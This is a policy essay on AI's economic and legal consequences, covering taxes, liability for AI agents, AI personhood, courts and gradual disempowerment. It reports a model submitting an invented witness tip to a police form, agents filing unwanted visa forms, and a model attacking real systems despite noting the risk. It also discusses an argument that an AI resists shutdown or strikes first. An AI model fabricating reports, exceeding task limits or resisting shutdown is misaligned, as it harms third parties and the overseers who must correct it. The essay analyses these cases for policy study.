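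However, the paper reached its verdict through an automated evaluation by multiple AI agents. Most of these scenarios have never happened, so the agents' judgement can't be checked against results. If the agents share a model or similar training, their agreement is also much weaker evidence than agreement among economists who started from different views. The recommendation therefore has to be judged on its reasoning, which has a gap if the negative income tax must be funded by a tax on wages.

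Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals for the United States to the unemployment rate. At around 5 per cent, it suggests training grants, looser occupational licensing and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. It also suggests opening the existing capital accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. At 10 per cent, it prioritises larger unemployment benefits, with help for particular industries and for basic needs, and perhaps incentives for firms to automate more slowly. For unprecedented unemployment, the company mentions basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity, but says it is less certain what would work.

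Unemployment may be the wrong trigger. If Imas and colleagues are right, pay can fall far while almost everyone keeps a job, and a plan that waited for 10 per cent unemployment would start too late. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and the labour share, but it gives no threshold for either.

Some proposals would also spend very little relative to the size of the problem. Anthropic's earlier collection of ideas includes a scheme for workers displaced by automation that would start at about $700 million a year. If American unemployment rose from 5 to 10 per cent, some 8.5 million more people would be out of work, and that starting budget would provide roughly $80 a year for each of them. The proposal is for the scheme to grow with the number of people displaced, with an expansion paid for by a tax on the AI revenue of very large companies.

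Anthropic says it is willing to help fund its recommendations, and it accepts that token or computing taxes would reduce its revenue. But it is still an interested party, and its recommendations also include faster permits for data centres, which would help the company even if AI caused no job losses. Putting AI shares into millions of savings accounts would spread the gains, but millions of voters would then lose money whenever Congress raised taxes on AI companies.

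### Countries that own no AI companies

All these schemes assume that a government can reach the income it wants to share. Many governments could not, because the companies and data centres would be in other countries. Suppose foreigners own 30 of the 75 that capital earns in the worked budget. If the government can tax foreign and domestic owners alike, a 43 per cent tax is still enough. Foreign owners then take 17 out of the country, and domestic owners keep 25.5 instead of the 42.5 they would keep if they owned all the capital.

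If the foreign companies report their profits in a tax haven, raising the same money from the 45 that domestic owners earn takes a tax rate of 72 per cent, and those owners would probably move their capital too. Growiec and colleagues note that when income flows abroad, measured inequality inside the country may fall, but only because the country as a whole has become poorer. In their framework, it makes no difference to the population whether the income goes to foreigners or to an AI system accountable to nobody.

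A government can try to tax companies according to where their customers are. The tax lawyer David Gamage, whose ideas appear in Anthropic's collection, suggests treating a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and dividing its profits among governments by sales. If Kenya accounted for 2 per cent of an AI company's sales, it could tax 2 per cent of the company's worldwide profit. Gamage was writing about American states, and a small country would have less power to make a foreign company disclose its accounts. VAT on AI subscriptions is easier to collect, but local customers would probably pay most of it through higher prices.

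Governments could also buy shares in the foreign companies. Norway can do this because it saved its oil money. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* notes that much of the developing world already has heavy public debt and little money for costly AI projects. A government that borrows at 10 per cent to buy shares returning 7 per cent makes its citizens poorer. The Center sees helping local businesses use AI productively as a better opportunity.

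The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* similarly argues that developing countries do not need to build giant models, but should adapt AI to local languages and needs instead of only buying foreign tools. They should also make sure their systems work with several suppliers, so that they do not depend on one. It favours cheap tools that run over text messages or basic phones, and reports that AI is already speeding up medical screening and giving farmers better weather forecasts. These gains go straight to users, so governments do not need taxes to distribute them.

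Poor countries may also have more time. Roy reports in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* that the World Bank finds the share of jobs generative AI could automate is over three times as large in rich countries as in poorer ones, where fewer people work in offices. Countries that sell office work abroad, as the Philippines does with its call centres, are exceptions. They could lose export income quickly and would have no claim on the profits of the foreign companies that replaced them.

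Any larger sharing between countries would depend on agreements that do not exist. Growiec and colleagues cite the view that a fully automated world would need a global basic income. But Kenyans cannot vote to tax companies in California, so their income would depend on the goodwill of richer countries. On Trammell and Ho's scale, that is the same as living on gifts, which they say nobody proposes to rely on. Rich countries as a group have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of their national income in foreign aid.

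## Law for a world of AI agents

A tax on income from AI needs an owner to pay it, and courts need someone to hold responsible when an AI agent breaks a promise or harms a stranger. Courts are used to dealing with people, whose intentions they can infer, whose property they can seize, and who don't want to lose their liberty or reputation. Companies have no minds, but courts have long treated what directors and employees know as the company's knowledge. An AI agent can sign up for services, move money and file official forms, but it is unclear whether it has a mind, assets or anything to lose.

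In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain why a court would struggle to work out what an agent intended. A judge deciding what a burglar intended can at least draw on experience of other people. Early AI systems pursued goals that their designers had written down, but developers now train agents by machine learning, which routinely leaves nobody sure what the agents are trying to achieve.

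### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It wrote that it could "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. No such witness existed, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the page did not describe a suspect.

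Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, in a test, Anthropic told Claude to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Claude had left the name and contact fields blank, the notification email went to spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs ten weeks later, on 28 September, and stopped the test that day. It told the police only on 7 October, explaining that it had first needed to finish a technical review. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal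 use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair, but the company deserves little credit because a police spam filter stopped the tip.

A person who sent the same tip, knowing it to be false, would have committed a crime. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Perjury and Falsification in Official Matters*, a chapter of the state's criminal code, makes it a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence "when he knows he has no information" about it. Similar offences require an intent to mislead a public servant or a knowingly false entry in a government record. Nobody can be convicted of sending this tip. No employee had a guilty mind, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until September. Claude wrote it, but Pennsylvania prosecutes only human beings and organisations, and Anthropic thinks the model was merely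 producing example content for its task.

In other cases an agent's transcript reads more like evidence of guilt. Anthropic studied incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Researchers rewrote part of one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, though it noted a greater chance of real harm. American courts call people reckless if they consciously ignore a serious risk, and such notes would count against a human hacker. But it is hard to see what a court could do with a guilty model. Its owner can copy, retrain or delete it, and nobody knows whether the prospect of punishment would change its behaviour.

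A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the police could bring it against Anthropic. They would have to show that Anthropic took less care than a reasonable company would and that this caused them a loss. The lack of care seems fairly easy to show. Anyone who sends an agent to random live web pages can foresee that some will contain forms, and a ban on "anything destructive" leaves the agent to decide what is destructive. The loss would be harder to show, because it comes to some staff time, and many American courts do not let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services from whoever made them necessary.

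Negligence claims will also become weaker as obvious mistakes disappear. Suppose a developer tested its model thoroughly, a customer gave it a sensible instruction, and the model harmed a stranger in a way that neither had foreseen. Both were reasonably careful, so the stranger has no negligence claim against either.

### Contracts and companies

Contract law handles simple software well. Under a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, a person's software can bind them to a deal they never looked at. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a traveller whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

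The law is hard to apply to AI agents when a case depends on what one side knew. In 2017 a fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled them, arguing that the side that gained must have known there was a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled that the exchange had broken its contract, because the programmer who wrote the winning program had not known of any mistake. The court's method doesn't work for a modern agent, because no programmer decides in advance how it will trade.

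Company law relies on directors who can be sued. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. The rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form one, write into its operating agreement that software makes all decisions, and then withdraw. The software would in effect control a legal entity that can own property and go to court. Other lawyers doubt that judges would accept this, and many states dissolve an LLC with no members.

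A company could also put AI in charge without such a trick. Its human directors could approve whatever an AI system recommended, and the company would still comply with Delaware's rule. Hadfield and Koh note that OpenAI's five-stage scheme for AI development ends with systems that can function as entire organisations. The directors of a company run by such a system would still have something to lose, but they might understand little of what they were signing.

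### Who should pay

Anthropic both made and ran the model that sent the murder tip, so a rule aimed at developers and a rule aimed at users would apply to the same company. To separate the two roles, suppose a marketing firm with five employees had rented Claude and given it the same task. Suppose also that the tip had reached detectives, who spent 80 hours on it at $75 an hour, a loss of $6,000.

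Strict liability would make the developer pay whether or not it had been careless. Developers can fix a fault for every customer at once. If preventing false reports costs $100,000, the marketing firm will not spend that to avoid one $6,000 bill, but a developer that expects to pay for fifty such incidents will. Repeated mistakes are realistic. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form.

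The economist Steven Shavell described a further advantage of strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company that pays only when it has been careless will take care, but it has little reason to do less of a risky activity, as it would if it paid for every accident it caused. Strict liability would give Anthropic a reason to ask whether it should test agents on strangers' live websites at all.

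The case against a strict rule is that developers cannot see or control everything their customers do. Some publish models that anyone can download and alter, and such a rule might make them stop. Others might refuse to serve hospitals or small businesses, whose mistakes could be expensive.

Making users liable would resemble the old rule that an employer pays for harm an employee causes in the course of work, even if the employer was blameless. The user chooses the task, profits from it and can insist on approving each form before the agent sends it. But a small firm may have no way of knowing that a model tends to invent witnesses, and it may go bankrupt before paying for a serious accident. Victims would also have to find the user. The Philadelphia tip was anonymous, and the police learned where it came from only because Anthropic told them.

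Strict liability could make that kind of honesty rarer, because a company that has to pay for every incident in its logs has a reason not to read them. Lawmakers would probably have to combine liability with a duty to report and heavier penalties for harm that a company failed to look for. In October 2026, the White House ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), but an invented witness statement may not count as a security incident.

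Compulsory insurance would ensure that money is available to compensate people harmed by AI agents, as it does for car accidents. Insurers could charge more for agents that can submit forms without a person's approval. To set such prices, they need years of claims data, which they do not yet have. They could also face many claims at once, because one faulty update to a popular model might cause the same mistake for thousands of customers on the same day. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If many insurers use them, compulsory insurance could amount to a ban on agents, because cover would be hard to buy.

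Another option is to make owners register each agent and set aside money to cover the harm it causes. A register would solve the problem of the anonymous tip if every form an agent sent carried a number that the police could look up. The money is a less reliable safeguard. Suppose an agent with $1,000 in its account has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected harm is $10,000, but the owner who funded the account stands to lose only $10 on average, so has no reason to spend more than that on prevention. A large compulsory deposit would help, but it would keep out small firms.

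| Rule | Who bears the $6,000 | Who has reason to be more careful |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as now | The police, unless they can prove that someone was careless | Anthropic and the firm, but only up to what a court would call reasonable |
| Strict liability for developers | Anthropic | Anthropic, in training, testing and choosing customers |
| Strict liability for users | The marketing firm, if it can pay | The firm, in choosing tasks and checking results |
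| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, and then everyone who pays premiums | Whoever can get a lower premium by reducing the risk |
| Registered agent with its own fund | The fund, and the police for anything above it | The owner, up to the size of the fund |
| Legal personhood for the agent | The agent, out of its own property | The agent, if it cares about its property |

Developer liability fits this accident best, since Anthropic was in the best position to fix the fault. It would fit much less well if the marketing firm had asked for fake witnesses. A sensible rule would probably make the developer pay by default and let it recover the money from a user who caused the harm on purpose or ignored clear warnings.

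### Whether agents should own things

Some computer scientists want agents to own property for practical reasons. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that an agent doing scientific research for one organisation would need a way to pay other organisations' agents for resources. It could do this without legal personhood by spending its organisation's money, as an employee does with a company card. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents whose identities do not depend on any human operator. They would hold their own cryptographic wallets and make binding agreements on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. A blockchain can enforce payments between agents, but it can't compensate people harmed by an agent's mistakes, such as a murder victim's family given a false lead.

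The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a more ambitious case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They want AI systems to have a few private-law rights, mainly to make contracts, hold property and sue when someone wrongs them, and their reason is human safety rather than the welfare of machines. The argument starts with an advanced AI whose goals differ from people's:

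1. The law treats the AI as property, so its owners may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like.
2. An AI that wants to pursue its own goals therefore has a reason to resist or strike first.
3. People can work this out, which gives them a reason to strike first as well. Both sides would do better at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it.
4. Enforceable contracts let the two sides trade in small steps. Each exchange leaves both better off, and the prospect of many more makes an attack expensive.

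In their view, a bare promise not to delete an AI would not serve the same purpose, because the AI would have little reason to believe it.

The fourth step depends on people having something worth buying. Suppose an AI could seize 20 by attacking, while peaceful trade brings it 3 a year. Over ten years trade brings 30, so the AI keeps the peace. If human work becomes worth so little that trade brings only 1 a year, the ten-year total is 10, and the AI gains more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, but, as with wages, the gain from trade could be tiny. The argument also requires the AI to want property and plan for the future. If Hadfield and Koh are right that agents' goals are opaque, nobody could check this before granting the rights.

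Rights would also not have prevented the Philadelphia tip. Nothing suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wanted money or feared deletion. Anthropic attributes most of its recent incidents to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that companies could use electronic persons to avoid their own liability. A firm could give each agent very little money and tell victims to sue the agent. Owners can already use ordinary companies in a similar way. Courts sometimes make the owners pay when a company was only a shell, but only after long and uncertain lawsuits. Agents that own property, never die and work around the clock could also accumulate much of an economy's wealth, and taking it back would mean confiscating it from lawful owners.

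American legislators have mostly acted to prevent AI personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Idaho and Utah excluded animals and features of the natural world at the same time. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property, running companies or marrying, and would make their owners or developers liable for harm the systems cause. A ban on personhood alone doesn't settle who should pay for that harm. People could also get around such a ban, since American states generally recognise companies formed in other states.

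### Bills on developer liability

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective ones. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would shield developers from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish details about their models. Members have circulated newer drafts since, but by early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

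Product liability would suit the imaginary marketing firm better than the real test, in which Anthropic was using its own model and had not sold anything. A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island Senate came closer to fitting the test. It would have made developers of the most capable models liable for injuries to people who had not used them, whenever a model did something that would be negligent or criminal if an adult human did it. Judges would have assessed the model's conduct much as they assess a person's, without having to decide whether the model has a mind. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

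### Courts with too many cases

Someone has to decide disputes whatever the liability rules are, and AI makes it much cheaper to start one. Suppose a tenant wants $600 back from a landlord and a lawyer would charge $900. Suing isn't worth it even if she is certain to win. If AI can draft the claim for $5, suing becomes worthwhile, which helps people who could never afford a lawyer. But someone with only a 10 per cent chance of winning $600 now has a reason to file too, since that chance is worth $60.

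A court could charge a $100 fee and refund it to anyone who wins. The weak claimant would then lose $35 on average, while someone with a 60 per cent chance of winning would still gain $315. The fee separates strong claims from weak ones much as effort once did, but it also shuts out people who do not have $100 to risk, and waiving it for them would bring back their weak claims.

More defendants will also contest their cases. Most American debt cases now end in a default judgment because the defendant never replies, which lets courts process them quickly. AI could write those replies in minutes, and some would have merit, since debt collectors sometimes sue the wrong person or for the wrong amount. Every contested case takes up a judge's time, so better access to justice for defendants could mean longer waits for everyone.

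Courts already have trouble with AI-generated filings. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Fines work reasonably well on lawyers because they have a licence and a reputation to protect, but less well on people who represent themselves, for whom AI makes the biggest difference. Two federal judges also withdrew faulty orders of their own in 2025 and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft them.

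The obvious way to handle a flood of claims is to let AI decide some of them. The American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes out of court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction cases that need no live witnesses. A human arbitrator reviews its draft decisions. Both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator, and both can read the reasons for the decision.

It is less clear how an AI judge would behave when the law and people's sympathies conflict. *Judge AI* (2025), an early test by Posner and Saran, gave the model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and was not swayed by how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had done roughly the opposite. The model may appeal to people who want the same rule for everyone, but not to those who think mercy is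 part of a judge's job. The test covered only one appeal and one old model, so it cannot settle much.

An AI judge would also be easier to game. If lawyers can use the same model, they can test a thousand versions of their argument on it and file the one that wins, which they can't do with a human judge. A court could keep its model secret, but then losing parties would have trouble finding out why they lost. For small claims, an AI decision with a cheap appeal to a person may still be better than waiting two years for a hearing. The case for AI judges is much weaker in criminal trials, where a mistake can put someone in prison for years.

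### Licences for locked-up data

Cowen proposes a fixed fee for using companies' data, which he compares to paying a royalty to sing "Happy Birthday". This would be a kind of compulsory licence. American music law has worked partly like this since 1909. Once a song is out on record, other musicians may record their own version without permission, at a set rate of about 13 cents a copy.

A songwriter usually gains when someone else records her song, but a company's sales records or test results may be valuable only because its rivals lack them. If the fee were too low, firms would collect less data or hide what they had, and few developers would pay a fee high enough to cover the firms' losses. Someone would also have to price millions of datasets that have little in common, whereas music needs only one rate.

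Cowen's best example is a bankrupt company whose data nobody is using. The company has no business left to protect, and he argues that locking its data away encourages nobody to innovate. But valuable data seldom lies idle after a bankruptcy. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe failed in 2025, a non-profit led by its co-founder paid $305 million for the business, including the genetic data of millions of customers, and more than two dozen states argued in court that the sale should require the customers' consent. A compulsory licence would have taken money from the creditors and removed the chance to argue for that consent.

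A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems by applying only to data that contains no personal information and that no buyer has wanted for a couple of years after the bankruptcy. That would cover failed drug trials, engineering tests and maps, though somebody would first have to remove the names from the trial data. The "dead government databases" that Cowen also mentions are easier still. They have no creditors, and governments could open many of them without a new licence if they paid someone to find the files, check them for private details and convert them into a usable format.

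## Government and legitimacy

Governments raise most of their revenue by taxing people's earnings and spending, so they gain when their citizens are healthy, skilled and employed. This gives even ministers who care only about the budget a reason to build schools.

Governments also need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, officers of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Most refusals are much smaller, such as when a benefits clerk overlooks a late form.

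A ruler who ruins his taxpayers and alienates his army will probably lose power sooner or later, although needing people's labour has not always stopped rulers from starving and murdering them. Most people also pay taxes and obey laws without being forced, because they accept the government's right to rule, which is what legitimacy means here. If AI companies supplied the revenue and machines did the policing, a government could manage with much less of this cooperation.

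### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, the state and culture as these stop depending on human work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen without any AI system trying to take over. Their argument has six premises:

1. States, economies and cultures mostly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
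2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will earn those rewards more efficiently than people did.
5. The damage spreads. A company that grows rich by automating can spend the money on lobbying against limits on automation.
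6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and eventually unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends most on the third premise. An unemployed person can't strike, but her vote still counts as much as a banker's. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but decide less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A government with automated police could also ignore or cancel an election at less risk, since it could predict protests and stop them early.

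They distinguish mild from severe disempowerment. In the mild form, crime falls, services improve and officials take fewer bribes, but citizens gradually lose their say. In the severe form, the state treats people as a nuisance, and they struggle to keep basic freedoms. The mild form would be hard to oppose, because the usual measures of good government would all be improving.

Their fifth premise creates a difficulty for the tax and transfer schemes that economists propose. A government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income solves an economic problem, but it makes citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them. This is one reason it matters who owns the capital. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass AI taxes early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. That is sensible, but the tax would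 make the government more reliant on AI companies.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But data centres need planning permission, electricity and a reasonably calm country, and millions of voters who had lost their incomes might disrupt all three. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that any country that stopped would fall behind those that carried on. Their argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, so it is hard to know how many years of unrest a government would tolerate before slowing AI development.

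### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Economists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes from its citizens. Many such countries have done worse than their neighbours, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that a government living on AI revenue would likewise gain little from schools, wages or a safety net. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because AI won't run out and could also replace soldiers and officials.

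The Intelligence Curse suggests watching where governments get their money. It reports that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. It argues that the curse is taking hold when rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of states that depend on natural resources.

Oil money alone is a poor predictor of how a government treats people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and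 the president's small circle kept the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear, arguing that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt spend money on their people to stay in power, as Oman's did. This explanation strengthens Drago and Laine's case, because a government that could detect every plot would have less need to buy anyone off.

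Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. The economist Paul Krugman describes it as familiar but controversial, and notes that most of the discussion has been about small or poor countries. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries as far back as 1800 and found no sign that oil and minerals had made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started to receive most of the profits. If they are right, the harm depends on how much of the money reaches the government, and a state that taxed AI heavily would be more exposed than one that barely taxed it.

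Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, before anyone found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already fairly democratic did not. *Margin Play* (2026), a study of oil exploration off northern Brazil, attributes the difference between Norway and Nigeria to institutions built before or during extraction. It cites research on 3,800 African districts, which found that resource income did more good where institutions were stronger.

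Norway is a weaker test than it looks, though, because about 70 per cent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, so its government has always needed taxpayers. Botswana is a better exception. It was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, found diamonds a year later, and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years, and it left office peacefully. Kuwait became less democratic that same year. Its citizens pay no income tax and had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf, but the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

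These cases give rich democracies some reason for confidence that they could survive a change in their source of revenue. The cases cannot show what happens when a government no longer needs people to enforce its orders, since every oil state has had human police. Bahrain has recruited many of its police abroad, presumably because foreigners are less likely to side with protesters, but these recruits can still resign.

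In response to *The Intelligence Curse*, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that AI that could run an entire economy would already be dangerous enough to get rid of people, so AI takeover would be the more urgent worry. That might be true, but a government could become much less dependent on its citizens well before machines did everything.

### Cowen's quarrelsome alternative

In his London talk, Cowen discussed "AI sovereignty", politicians' term for national control over AI. He thinks governments and AI companies will compete and clash while depending on each other. He can imagine a government absorbing AI and becoming a "super government", but doesn't expect it. He expects officials to regulate by threat but seldom carry out the threats, because they need the companies. He calls this messy and "not narrowly democratic in the traditional sense". He also suspects that town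 mayors could lose power to national governments with better AI.

His example was the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and early in 2026 the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. An AI company can evidently refuse orders much as a general can, a check that Kulveit and colleagues don't emphasise. But nobody elected the company's directors, and the next supplier might agree to everything the Pentagon requests.

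Countries without large AI companies may also depend on foreign AI companies more than those companies depend on them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that foreign oil companies had to bargain with governments because the oil lay under their territory. AI companies instead present themselves as suppliers of something that any country can "grow". A government buying that service has no comparable resource to withhold, and the company may still extract money or data from the country while calling the arrangement sovereign.

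Cowen expects the quarrels over where legitimacy lies to restart whenever new models come out. In a 2026 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, he told Acemoglu, an economist, that an educated elite should decide policy as far as possible, and that other people need to feel included enough not to bring the system down. Acemoglu disagreed, blaming the power of that elite for liberalism's present crisis. Another problem with Cowen's position is that a government with automated police might not need to include people to survive.

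Endless argument about legitimacy would not support Cowen's view, because governments and companies could quarrel for decades while the public had no influence over either. A more useful test is whether voters can still force through something that ministers and AI companies both oppose, such as a ban on new data centres or a much larger tax on them. If they regularly can, Kulveit and colleagues are wrong about the third premise, at least so far. Cowen would be wrong if one side won outright, for instance if a government took over the leading companies and faced no further resistance.

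Public spending offers a second test. If governments keep paying for the care of severely disabled people as revenue from taxes on work shrinks, economic usefulness was probably never the main reason for that care. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much AI contributes to policy and how complicated laws are, as a sign of whether people can understand them. Complexity is a poor measure by itself, since tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. No rich democracy yet gets most of its revenue from AI, so these outcomes remain to be seen.

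### Rewriting the tax office's software

Governments need state capacity, the ability to carry out what they decide. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps individual tax records in the Individual Master File, a system that went live in 1962 and runs on millions of lines of code in a language few programmers can still read. In Every's *Institutions won't need a crisis to change*, an engineer rebuilding the system claims that one person with AI agents can now read every regulation, move every record and refound a bureaucracy.

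An IRS technology executive described a plan to have AI work out the rules in the agency's old code in Nextgov's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025). Engineers can then write those rules in a modern language and run both versions on the same tax returns. Any difference points to a mistake in the new code or to an old exception that nobody had written down. This is a good task for AI because people can check the answer, but checking requires staff who understand the old system.

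Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that more than 2,600 IRS technology staff, 31 per cent of the total, left between January and December 2025. One of those remaining said managers were "shoving AI at us" before the tools were ready. More than a year after pausing its old modernisation plan, the agency had not given details of the new one to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS started using a new processing engine for the Master File in 2025, but hundreds of other programs depend on that file.

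Managers have cut staff first and expect the technology to catch up. *'It's hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, removed more than a quarter of the 100,000 workers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A former head of the IRS expects the effects to last for years. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the agency has since hired over 4,000 people, but its size has hardly changed.

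IRS chief Frank Bisignano told senators that enforcement revenue was up 12 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). But five cases brought in about $2 billion of it, and audits can take years, so some of that money probably comes from work that staff did before the cuts. Better signs of failure would be a fall in revenue two or three years from now, late refunds, or a wrong tax bill that nobody at the agency can explain.

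The engineer's promise that change needs only "one person who decides to put their mind to it" is also a problem for legitimacy. His own example of the old way is from 1998, when the Senate heard taxpayers' horror stories and made the agency answer its phones. That process was slow, but the people with complaints had a say. Notes on the Crises (2025) objected that outsiders could not verify whether the cost-cutting team was obeying taxpayer privacy laws as it prepared to rewrite the software.

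### AI-assisted deliberation

Public deliberation, in which people hear one another's reasons before deciding, works well in a group of twenty but badly in a city of a million. AI may help by reading and combining what everyone submits. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts and chose the one likely to win the most support. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

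"AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation" (2024) reported that participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Groups also ended less divided than they began. The preference was modest, but an AI could mediate many more groups at once than a human could.

Larger exercises followed, including one in early 2025 in which nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's next 25 years and cast over a million votes on one another's proposals. AI tools from Google sorted the results, and the organisers found more than 2,000 proposals with at least 80 per cent support. The exercise did not make people choose between these proposals. Agreeing that a town should have more doctors and better pavements is much easier than agreeing on which to pay for first.

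In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It found nearly the same themes as officials who had read every reply. A similar tool could help a council handle five thousand objections, although the council still would not know how many came from people who cared.

The main danger is that whoever controls the mediator can bias the result. A study of nearly 77,000 British adults, published in *Science* in December 2025, found that the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government could check for bias by giving the same submissions to several unrelated models and comparing the summaries. It should also ask dissenters whether the summary states their view fairly. If dissenters keep saying no, or if officials praise every exercise but never change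 a plan because of one, the deliberation has failed, even if the average participant is satisfied.

### Limits on automated enforcement

Tax officials already use AI to decide whom to investigate. According to Money, a model trained on past audits gives each return a risk score, and a person reviews the result before the agency opens an audit. The IRS had 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

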